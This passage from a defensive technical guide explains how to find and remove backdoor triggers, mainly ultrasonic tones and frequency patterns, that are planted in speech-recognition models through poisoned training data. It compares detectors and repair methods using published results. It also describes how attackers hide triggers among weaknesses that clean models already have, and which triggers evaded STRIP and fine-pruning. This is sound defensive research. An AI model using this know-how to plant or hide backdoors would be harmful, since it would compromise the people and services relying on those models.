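A transcription model produces no labels to count, so the tester has to transcribe each recording with and without the tone, compare the transcripts, and look for an added word or phrase that recurs across unrelated recordings.

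### From image artefacts to model sensitivity

Research on frequency and backdoors began with images. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues found that the triggers then in use left persistent artefacts in an image's fine detail. They trained the detector described earlier on clean images altered to imitate these artefacts, so it needed no examples from a real attack. But it examines only the images it is given, so it can't search a model for a trigger that nobody has submitted.

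Attackers soon took frequency into account. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes an invisible trigger built from the frequency components the model is most sensitive to. In 2023, *Don't FREAK Out* still described defences against frequency-based backdoors as very scarce and said existing ones had failed in some scenarios.

The usual way to measure this sensitivity is the Fourier heatmap, which Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used to study how well image models cope with noise and blur. They add one wave pattern at a time to an image X:

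X′ = X + r v U(i, j).

U(i, j) is a pattern of stripes with a single spacing and direction, scaled to a total strength of 1. The number v sets the strength of the disturbance, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A map shows the model's error rate for each pattern as one point, with coarse patterns in the middle and fine ones at the edge.

The tone sweep is a coarse version of this for sound, since a pure tone is the one-dimensional equivalent of a stripe pattern. But a heatmap of error rates doesn't show whether the wrong answers are all the same, which matters most for finding a backdoor. Two speech models may both get 90% of clips wrong at 21 kHz, one because it always answers "on" and the other because its answers are scattered over thirty words. The tester therefore has to record the labels as well as the errors.

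Clean models also have sensitive regions. On two image collections, Yin and colleagues found that a normally trained model was highly sensitive to every kind of pattern except the coarsest. Training with random noise added to the images made models much less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to the coarsest. A tester who compares a suspect speech model with reference models should therefore train the references with the same kinds of added noise as the suspect model. Otherwise their sensitivity maps may differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

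### Heatmaps of speech models

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of heatmap to design the weak stripe triggers described earlier. A bright spot on it represents a stripe pattern in the spectrogram, not a tone of one pitch.

A defender can compute the same map. The spectrograms in that study allow about 8,000 distinct stripe patterns, so a map based on 100 clips takes around 800,000 queries. This is practical for someone who has the model's files, but probably not for someone who pays for each request to an online service.

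The map may still not identify the trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose their trigger from roughly the 5% of patterns that had the strongest effect on a clean model, and they report that maps from different models trained on the same data look similar. An attacker who does this hides the trigger among weaknesses that clean models already have. The tester then has to look for a spot that is much brighter on the suspect model's map than on the reference maps, or for one where all the errors produce the same label.

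### Removing one band at a time

The opposite test removes frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes earlier image studies that filtered out individual frequency components, or kept only one band, and measured the effect on accuracy.

Removing a frequency band from clean recordings can't reveal an ultrasonic backdoor, because clean recordings don't contain the trigger tone. It shows only which frequencies the model uses for its normal task, and models use more of them than people might expect. Yin and colleagues trained image models on heavily filtered pictures and got over 50% accuracy with fine detail that is almost invisible to people, and over 30% with blobs of colour. The word recogniser that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 57.1% with the finest 5% of stripe patterns in the spectrogram and 57.9% with the coarsest 5%. A loss of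 accuracy after removing a band is therefore normal.

The test is much more useful with a suspicious clip, such as one labelled "on" in which the speaker says "left". The tester removes one 1 kHz band at a time and records the model's output, which takes 22 queries for audio up to 22 kHz. If the model outputs "left" when the band from 20.5 to 21.5 kHz is missing and "on" in every other case, something in that band caused the wrong answer. This also makes it unlikely that the model simply memorised the clip with its false label, since a memorised clip would probably still give "on" without its ultrasonic part.

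The tester can then extract the suspicious band and add it to 100 clean clips of other words. This preserves the band's original strength and timing, and any combination of tones within it, all of which the tester has to guess in a sweep. In the case of the ten "on" clips with a shared peak, if adding the peak makes the model label most of the clean clips "on" but has no such effect on reference models, the model has learned the peak as a trigger. It may have learned it by accident from the humming laptop, but an attacker could still exploit it.

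### Neural Cleanse

A tester with full access to a network can use an optimiser to search for the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label. Getting a network to label every "left", "seven" and "cat" as "on" should normally take a large change to the input. If a small trigger is enough, the smallest change that works for "on" can't be larger than that trigger.

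For each label t, the optimiser looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimise

average of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ), t) + λ |m|,

where x is a clean input, f the network, L the error measured against label t, and ⊙ multiplication cell by cell. Where the mask is 0, the input stays unchanged. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The term |m| adds up the mask, and λ determines how strongly the optimiser prefers a small one.

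After repeating this for every label, the tester checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest. The anomaly index is the distance between a mask's size and the median size, divided by a robust estimate of the standard deviation (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). In one infected traffic-sign model, the median was 64.5, the estimated deviation 13.2 and the smallest mask 16.1, which gives an index of 3.7. The method flags a model if a small mask has an index above 2.

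The threshold may flag clean models when there are many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would lie more than two deviations below the median by chance. With thirty labels, about half of all clean models would have at least one such label. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, and the actual rate could be much lower. Here too, the tester should measure it on clean reference models.

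The method also assumes that most labels have no backdoor, and its basic form works poorly for triggers that affect only some classes. Wang and colleagues considered checking whether a model's ordinary mistakes favour one label, which takes less computation, but this consistently failed to detect the backdoor in one of their infected models.

In the published test on speech, Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoors. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a convolutional network that recognises Speech Commands words. The index was 1.40 for the model they had attacked through poisoned data and 1.59 for the one they had attacked while acting as a training service, so the method flagged neither. They don't report the index of a clean network for comparison. Neural Cleanse probably missed the trigger because it looks for a small mask, whereas the trigger changes nearly every cell of the spectrogram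 by a tiny amount.

### Searching where the trigger is small

The same problem can affect a plain 21 kHz tone. Whether a mask can be small depends on the form of the input in which the optimiser searches. These are calculated values for a one-second tone in a one-second clip at 44.1 kHz, with the frames and mel bands used earlier:

| Where the optimiser searches | What the tone changes | Share of the input |
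|---|---|---|
| Waveform | all 44,100 samples | 100% |
| Spectrogram, 552 rows | a few rows | under 1% |
| Log mel values, 40 bands | one band | 2.5% |
| MFCCs | every coefficient in every frame | 100% |
| Fourier transform of the whole clip | one frequency in about 22,000 | 0.005% |

Applying Neural Cleanse directly to the MFCCs that Koffas and colleagues used would therefore mean searching for a small patch that doesn't exist. Searching the log mel values and then computing the MFCCs would probably work much better. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a documented ultrasonic trigger.

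A scanner called FreeB comes closest to an automatic search in frequency space. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, built it for images. It applies the mask after a Fourier transform F and then converts the result back:

g(x) = F⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ F(x) + m ⊙ δ).

The optimiser again searches for a change that makes the model give every input the same label, but the penalty now applies to the change in the frequencies. A version for sound could use the Fourier transform of the clip to look for tones, or the Fourier transform of the spectrogram to look for the stripe patterns of Zhang and colleagues. Their trigger is compact in the spectrogram's transform because it starts from about 5% of the positions there.

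Tao and colleagues built FreeB to find out whether models have such weaknesses without any poisoning, rather than to catch attackers. They found them in 20 normally trained image models, where small frequency patterns sent inputs to one chosen label with an average success rate of 89.40%. A powerful optimiser can find something that looks like a backdoor in a clean model, so a high success rate alone is not evidence of an attack.

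### FreqReX and the frequencies behind one answer

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) describes FreqReX, a tool that finds the frequencies behind an audio classifier's answer for a single recording, without access to the model's internals. A set of frequencies is sufficient if the model gives the original answer when it receives only that set, and no smaller part of the set produces that answer. The set is also necessary if removing it from the full recording changes the answer.

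The tool works in four stages:

1. It computes the Fourier transform of the whole recording and divides the frequencies into groups, which need not be neighbours.
2. It submits different combinations of groups to the model, with the others removed, and splits the groups that matter into smaller ones.
3. It ranks each frequency by responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. It repeats the process until the ranking hardly changes.
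4. Starting from silence, it adds frequencies in order of rank until they are sufficient, and continues until they are also necessary.

Kelly and Chockler tested five models that recognise musical genres and three that recognise emotions in singing. One genre model needed on average only 0.26% of the frequencies to classify a recording as blues, but 41.23% to classify one as disco.

They then changed the strength of the highest-ranked frequencies, starting with one and adding more, up to 1,000. Their headline result is that changing one of about 240,000 frequencies altered the genre 58% of the time. This figure matches only one of the eight models, and the detailed results suggest it is a share of the successful attempts. For another model, the paper reports 69% for up to five frequencies but only 55% for up to 1,000, which makes sense only if the 69% is a share of the successes. The last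 column below is calculated on that basis.

| Model | Task | Answer changed with up to 1,000 frequencies | Share of these that took one frequency | One frequency, as a share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilHuBERT, first version | genre | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| DistilHuBERT, second version | genre | 78% | 48% | 37% |
| Wav2Vec2 | genre | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| Whisper | genre | 82% | 25% | 21% |
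| AST | genre | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Wav2Vec2 | emotion | 99% | 79% | 78% |
| DistilHuBERT | emotion | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Whisper | emotion | 99% | 9% | 9% |

Even the lower figures are striking because these are ordinary public models, and Kelly and Chockler planted no backdoors in them. A tester who took sensitivity to one frequency as proof of a backdoor would have to conclude that all eight models have one.

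The frequencies FreqReX found differ from backdoor triggers in several ways. The tool chose a frequency separately for each recording and counted any change in the model's answer as a success, whichever label came out. Many of its changes to the audio were also so small that they disappeared when the audio was saved as an ordinary WAV file, whereas a trigger in a speech corpus has to survive being stored.

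These results don't extend to ultrasound. A 30-second recording with 240,000 frequencies has a 16 kHz sampling rate, so the models can't have received anything above 8 kHz. FreqReX also works only with frequencies that the recording already contains, so it can't discover a 21 kHz trigger from clean clips. Like band removal, it becomes useful once the tester has a suspicious clip. If the sufficient set for "on" is a narrow peak at 21 kHz with none of the speech, and the same peak appears in the sets for other suspicious clips, the tester knows to transplant that peak.

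### Comparing a candidate with clean models

A frequency or pattern that these searches find is only a candidate. A likely trigger should work on many new clips with different speakers, push most of them to one label, and have a much stronger effect than it has in clean models. FreqReX's single frequencies were never checked against the first two criteria. The patterns that FreeB found in clean image models met both, so the comparison with clean models is the most important of the three.

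The tester can make that comparison by trying the same candidate on models trained on other data. Tao and colleagues found that the weaknesses of normally trained models come mainly from the training data, and that models trained on the same data often share them. They searched for patterns that worked on three image models, then applied them to models with different designs but the same training data. Most of the patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time. A planted trigger should have much less effect on a model that was not trained on the poisoned recordings.

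Suppose adding a 21 kHz tone makes the suspect model output "on" for 98% of clips, while ten clean reference models output the spoken word or various wrong ones. The tone is then unlikely to be exploiting an ordinary weakness. If most of the reference models also output "on", the tone probably exploits something in the way such models process speech. The reference models must not be trained on the suspect corpus, because they would learn the same backdoor and make a planted trigger look like an ordinary weakness.

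## Screening live inputs and repairing a model already trained

A team that has found or strongly suspects a trigger can clean the corpus and retrain the model, repair the current weights, or leave the weights unchanged and block triggered inputs before they reach the model.

| Option | Data needed | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | the whole corpus without the poisoned recordings | the full training setup | a complete training run |
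| Repair the weights | a small trusted set, often 5% of the training data in published tests | the model's weights | a short training run, usually with some loss of accuracy |
| Block triggered inputs | none for a filter; 1,000 to 2,000 trusted recordings for some published detectors | the live input path and the model's answers | very little for a filter; 10 to 100 extra model runs per input for a detector |

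Retraining is the only option that removes the poisoned weights completely. It takes little compute for a small word recogniser and a great deal for a large transcription model. If the poisoned recordings entered only during fine-tuning, the team can return to the original pretrained weights and repeat just that stage. A company that uses another company's model through an online service has neither the corpus nor the weights, so it can only block inputs.

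A low-pass filter is the obvious way to block a known ultrasonic tone. Detectors are more useful when the trigger is unknown or lies in the speech band.

### Mixing an input with other clips

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", is the detector that most later work uses for comparison. It began as a method for images. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to text and speech. (This is not the paper that introduced Telltale.)

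Suppose the detector receives a clip of "left". It makes 100 copies and adds a different clean recording to each, so one copy might contain both "left" and "seven". The network should classify many of these mixtures with low confidence. But if the clip contains a trigger for "on", the network should keep classifying the copies as "on" with high confidence, because every copy still contains the trigger.

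The detector measures this with the average entropy of the network's outputs:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where N is the number of copies and yₙᵢ the probability the network gives to label i for copy n. With ten labels, H lies between 0 (complete certainty) and 3.3 bits (pure guessing). The defender computes H for a set of clean clips and picks a threshold that flags, say, the lowest 3% of them.

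This formula measures the network's confidence in its prediction for each copy, but not whether the predictions agree. A clean clip whose copies produce "left", "seven" and "two", each with near certainty, also gets a low score. On spoken digits, the threshold for 3% false alarms was 0.066 bits for one network, equivalent to giving one label a probability of about 99.5%. That network's predictions were evidently very confident for both clean and triggered clips.

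STRIP still worked fairly well when Gao and colleagues tested it with a burst of random noise as the trigger. At a false alarm rate of 3%, it missed 5.30% of the triggered clips on a network that takes the raw waveform and 5.45% on one that takes spectrograms. For the first network, the miss rate falls to 3.55% if triggered clips that failed to produce the target label are excluded. Triggers that worked more reliably were also easier to detect, so an attacker who weakens a trigger to avoid STRIP also makes it less effective.

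*SpeechGuard* changes how the detector mixes the clips. Plain addition lets a loud recording drown out a quiet one, so *SpeechGuard* scales each added recording until the incoming clip is 10 decibels stronger. One of its test triggers is called an "ultrasonic pulse" but is a 6 kHz tone, well within human hearing. At a 1% false alarm rate on Speech Commands, the detector missed 0.7% of clips with this tone when the model was a convolutional network and 9.95% when it was an LSTM with attention.

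### Adding harmless distortions

Mixing works badly when the trigger is a property of the whole recording, such as a room echo. The second recording has no such echo, so the mixture no longer resembles the poisoned training clips. STEP, the detector that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, therefore also checks whether slight noise or a change of room acoustics alters the model's label. Such changes shouldn't affect a clean clip's label, but they may damage a trigger enough for the model to return to the correct one.

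For each input, STEP makes 26 extra queries:

- In 15 of them, it mixes the input with random clean recordings, at three different ratios with five recordings each, and counts how often the label changes. Unusually few changes are suspicious.
- In the other 11, it applies mild distortions, including added noise, room echo, low-pass filtering, resampling and changes of speed. Unusually many changes are suspicious.

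Two one-class classifiers, trained only on clean recordings, turn these results into two scores. STEP averages the scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings. STEP needs only the model's label for each query, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities, which many online services don't return.

The main test used a speaker-recognition network with 251 speakers and seven kinds of trigger. The table gives the AUROC and the equal error rate. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one (guessing gives 50%). The equal error rate is the share of triggered inputs the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of clean inputs.

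| Trigger | STRIP: AUROC | STRIP: equal error rate | STEP: AUROC | STEP: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 0.77% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 0.52% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 0.12% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| PBSM (raised pitch, masked sound) | 91.61% | 14.51% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| JingleBack (altered style) | 88.42% | 18.97% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
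| Emotional voice | 76.56% | 29.67% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 30.19% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Average | 90.39% | 13.54% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STEP is barely better than STRIP at detecting a plain sine tone. Its advantage is in detecting triggers that change the whole recording, such as room echo, and comes from the distortions. For room echo, STEP's AUROC was 58.13% with mixing alone and 94.04% with distortions alone. For the sine tone, mixing alone did better, with 99.84% compared with 89.52% for distortions alone.

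Two detectors designed for images did no better than guessing on any of the seven triggers. One of them, NEO, replaces 100 milliseconds of the clip at a time with noise, so it can't remove a trigger that runs through the whole clip.

STEP also did well in the meeting-room loudspeaker test by Wang and colleagues, which used the sine tone, an environmental sound and a room echo as triggers on two tasks. Three phones made 180 recordings. About 175 of the attacks succeeded, and STEP detected all of these. Every recording contained a trigger, so the test didn't measure how often STEP would flag ordinary speech in the same room.

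Detection was less accurate for the kind of model used in the 21 kHz experiment. On spoken commands, the average equal error rate was 10.6% for a convolutional network and 11.7% for a recurrent one. These backdoors should also have been strong, because 20% of the training data was poisoned. If weaker backdoors are harder to detect, as the STRIP results suggest, the error rate might be higher for one learned from a few dozen clips.

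A real 21 kHz tone should show both signs. Speech sampled at 16 kHz contains nothing near 21 kHz, so mixing it in does not mask the tone. Low-pass filtering or resampling removes the tone and should restore the correct label. However, the detector has to work on the original wideband audio. It will find nothing in a 16 kHz copy, even if the model receives the wideband original.

STEP would need changes to work on transcription models, since almost any distortion alters a word somewhere in a long transcript. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the text changes rather than whether it changes at all, but they have not tested this. They also leave open whether an attacker who knows about STEP could design a trigger that avoids both checks.

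### What to do with a flagged input

As in the corpus search, most flagged inputs may be clean. Suppose a service receives 10,000 recordings a day and ten contain a trigger. At its average equal error rate of 4.54%, STEP would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 450 clean recordings. At the 0.06% reported for the "ultrasonic" tone, it would flag about six clean recordings a day, few enough for a person to check.

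*SpeechGuard* tries to clean flagged recordings instead of rejecting them. A neural network takes the spectrogram and produces a mask of the same size. The mask should be 1 wherever the speech is stronger than the trigger and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying the spectrogram by the mask removes the cells that the trigger dominates. The software then converts the result back to sound and passes it to the model.

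On Speech Commands, masking the 6 kHz tone reduced its success rate from 99.10% to 2.66% on the convolutional network, which then recognised 94.07% of the cleaned clips correctly. Cleaning recordings that had no trigger lowered accuracy by 3.25 percentage points, so a false alarm does little harm. A random-noise trigger overlaps with the speech, so masking it left only about 61% of the words recognisable.

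The researchers trained the network that produces the masks on 100 flagged clips, using clean counterparts to work out the correct masks, but an operator who has just received a suspicious recording rarely has a clean version of it. The operator can remove an ultrasonic tone without this network by applying a low-pass filter to every input. The filter deletes the same cells and requires no training or flagging.

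### Pruning idle neurons

A defender with access to the weights can try to remove the backdoor itself. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses the observation that triggered inputs activate some neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean recordings through the network, measures the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes the least active ones first. A short training run on clean data then restores some of the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs.

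In the original tests, pruning alone reduced the success rate of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%. It worked better on a face-recognition backdoor (99% to 0%) and worse on a traffic-sign backdoor (98% to 35%).

Later results on speech are much poorer. When Zhou and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a ten-word ResNet with a backdoor for their "ultrasonic" tone, attack success fell from 100% to 7.81%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 93.68% to 28.71%. Fine-pruning an LSTM left attack success at 97.21%. Fine-tuning the ResNet without pruning kept clean accuracy at 92.68%, so they may have pruned too much, but it also left attack success at 100%.

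The failure of ordinary fine-tuning is unsurprising because the model already labels most clean recordings correctly. Training on more of them produces only small corrections, and no example trains the model to ignore the trigger. Xiong and colleagues also tested fine-tuning against their group-delay trigger, and after 50 passes through 5% of the clean training data, the attack still worked almost as well as before.

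### Penalising large gradients

Zhou and colleagues compared neurons involved in the backdoor with neurons involved only in normal recognition by removing one neuron at a time and measuring how much worse the network became at each task. Neurons that contributed to the backdoor tended to have larger gradients on clean recordings, meaning that small changes to their weights changed the error more.

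Their method, gradient-norm fine-tuning, penalises this. In place of the usual error L_ce, training minimises

L(θ) = L_ce(θ) + λ ‖∇L_ce(θ)‖₂,

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L_ce for the gradient and λ for the strength of the penalty. Minimising this directly would require second derivatives, which are impractical for millions of weights. The researchers therefore compute the gradient twice. The first, g₁, is taken at the current weights, and the second, g₂, after a small trial step of length 0.05 in the direction of g₁. They return to the original weights and update them with 0.3g₁ + 0.7g₂. Each update takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

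With 5% of the clean training data, the results for the "ultrasonic" tone were:

| Network, words | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 10 | 100% | 0.21% | 93.68% | 90.50% |
| LSTM, 10 | 100% | 1.85% | 94.37% | 89.94% |
| Small convolutional, 10 | 99.97% | 23.17% | 91.23% | 78.61% |
| ResNet, 30 | 100% | 0.12% | 91.37% | 90.02% |
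| LSTM, 30 | 100% | 0.12% | 93.81% | 90.02% |

The last two rows have identical results after the repair, to two decimal places. That is unlikely for two such different networks and may be a copying error. The repair also worked poorly on the small convolutional network, which lost over 12 points of accuracy and still responded to the trigger almost a quarter of the time. Against JingleBack, the repair left attack success at 15.99% on the ten-word ResNet and 48.32% on the small network.

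More clean data mainly helps accuracy. For the ten-word ResNet and the same tone:

| Clean data used | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.86% | 85.15% |
| 5% | 0.21% | 90.50% |
| 10% | 1.04% | 92.87% |
| 20% | 2.47% | 94.70% |
| 40% | 0.76% | 95.64% |

A team that can vouch for 40% of its corpus should consider training a new model on that part instead.

The repair data must contain no poisoned clips. In the thirty-word example, a random 5% of the training set is about 1,860 clips, and on average four of them would be poisoned. The team should take the repair data from a trusted source, or search it for narrow peaks before using it.

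Neither repair method uses knowledge of the trigger. A defender who knows the tone could add it to some of the repair clips and keep their correct labels, which would directly train the model to ignore the tone. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, but it takes little extra work, and the tone test would show whether it worked.

### A weak pattern that passed both

The stripe trigger that Zhang and colleagues presented at the MobiCom conference in 2024 evaded both STRIP and fine-pruning. STRIP could not separate clean inputs from triggered ones because their entropy distributions were similar. No amount of pruning stopped the attack without a clear loss of accuracy.

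They give one example of each test, and they describe fine-pruning in the wrong order, with the most active neurons removed first. This may only be a slip in the wording, but if they ran it that way, they did not test the published method.

STRIP plausibly fails on the stripe pattern because the second voice mixed into the clip masks it. The pattern is weaker than the background noise and shares all its frequencies with speech, and the second voice is far stronger in many parts of the spectrogram. The network may therefore become as unsure as it would be with a clean clip. Mixing has much less effect on a 21 kHz tone, which raised the log energy of the top mel band by 9.2 in the earlier example. Halving the clip's volume during mixing cuts the tone's energy to a quarter, which lowers that value by only 1.4, and the added speech doesn't mask the tone.

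Fine-pruning assumes that the backdoor mostly uses neurons that clean speech does not. That is plausible for a tone in a band where clean speech has no energy. However, Zhang and colleagues built their trigger from patterns that a clean network already responded to, so the neurons that detect it probably also help to recognise words. Removing them then weakens both the backdoor and word recognition. Shared neurons can't be the whole explanation, since fine-pruning also did badly on the plain tone in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

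Neither STEP's seven triggers nor the seven used to test gradient-norm fine-tuning include this pattern, so good results on tones are no reason to expect either method to stop it.

### After confirming an ultrasonic trigger

Once a tester confirms that an ultrasonic tone controls a deployed model, the order of the next steps matters because some destroy evidence required for others.

1. Filter live inputs at once. The filter should remove the tone and as little speech as possible, and the team should measure clean accuracy with the filter before switching it on. When Xiong and colleagues put a 3.4 kHz low-pass filter in front of a trained speaker-recognition network, its clean accuracy fell from 98.89% to 13.59%, while their trigger, which lies in the speech band, still worked 98.92% of the time. Another network, which takes raw samples, fell only from 99.33% to 94.13%.

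2. Preserve the original files. Besides the unchanged uploads and their records, the team should keep the labels, the weights of the affected model and any live recordings that contain the tone. It should do this before anyone resamples or deletes anything.

3. Remove or relabel the poisoned clips. Removing 80 clips out of 37,000 costs practically nothing, so relabelling makes sense only where recordings are scarce. In that case, a person should listen to each clip and correct its label, and the team should also filter out the tone. Other recordings from the same contributor need a separate check.

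4. Retrain on the cleaned and band-limited corpus. Training must start from new random weights, or from pretrained weights older than the poisoned data. Continuing from the affected model would amount to ordinary fine-tuning, which left attack success at 100% in the test by Zhou and colleagues. If retraining has to wait, gradient-norm fine-tuning is a reasonable temporary repair, with the input filter still in place.

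5. Repeat the tone test on the new model with the input filter switched off, because otherwise the filter would hide a surviving backdoor. The tester should use the tone extracted from the poisoned clips as well as the full sweep, in case the attacker planted more than one frequency. If none of 300 clips of other words changes to the target label, the true rate is probably below 1%. The filter should then go back on, since even a clean model can respond unpredictably to a band it never received in training.
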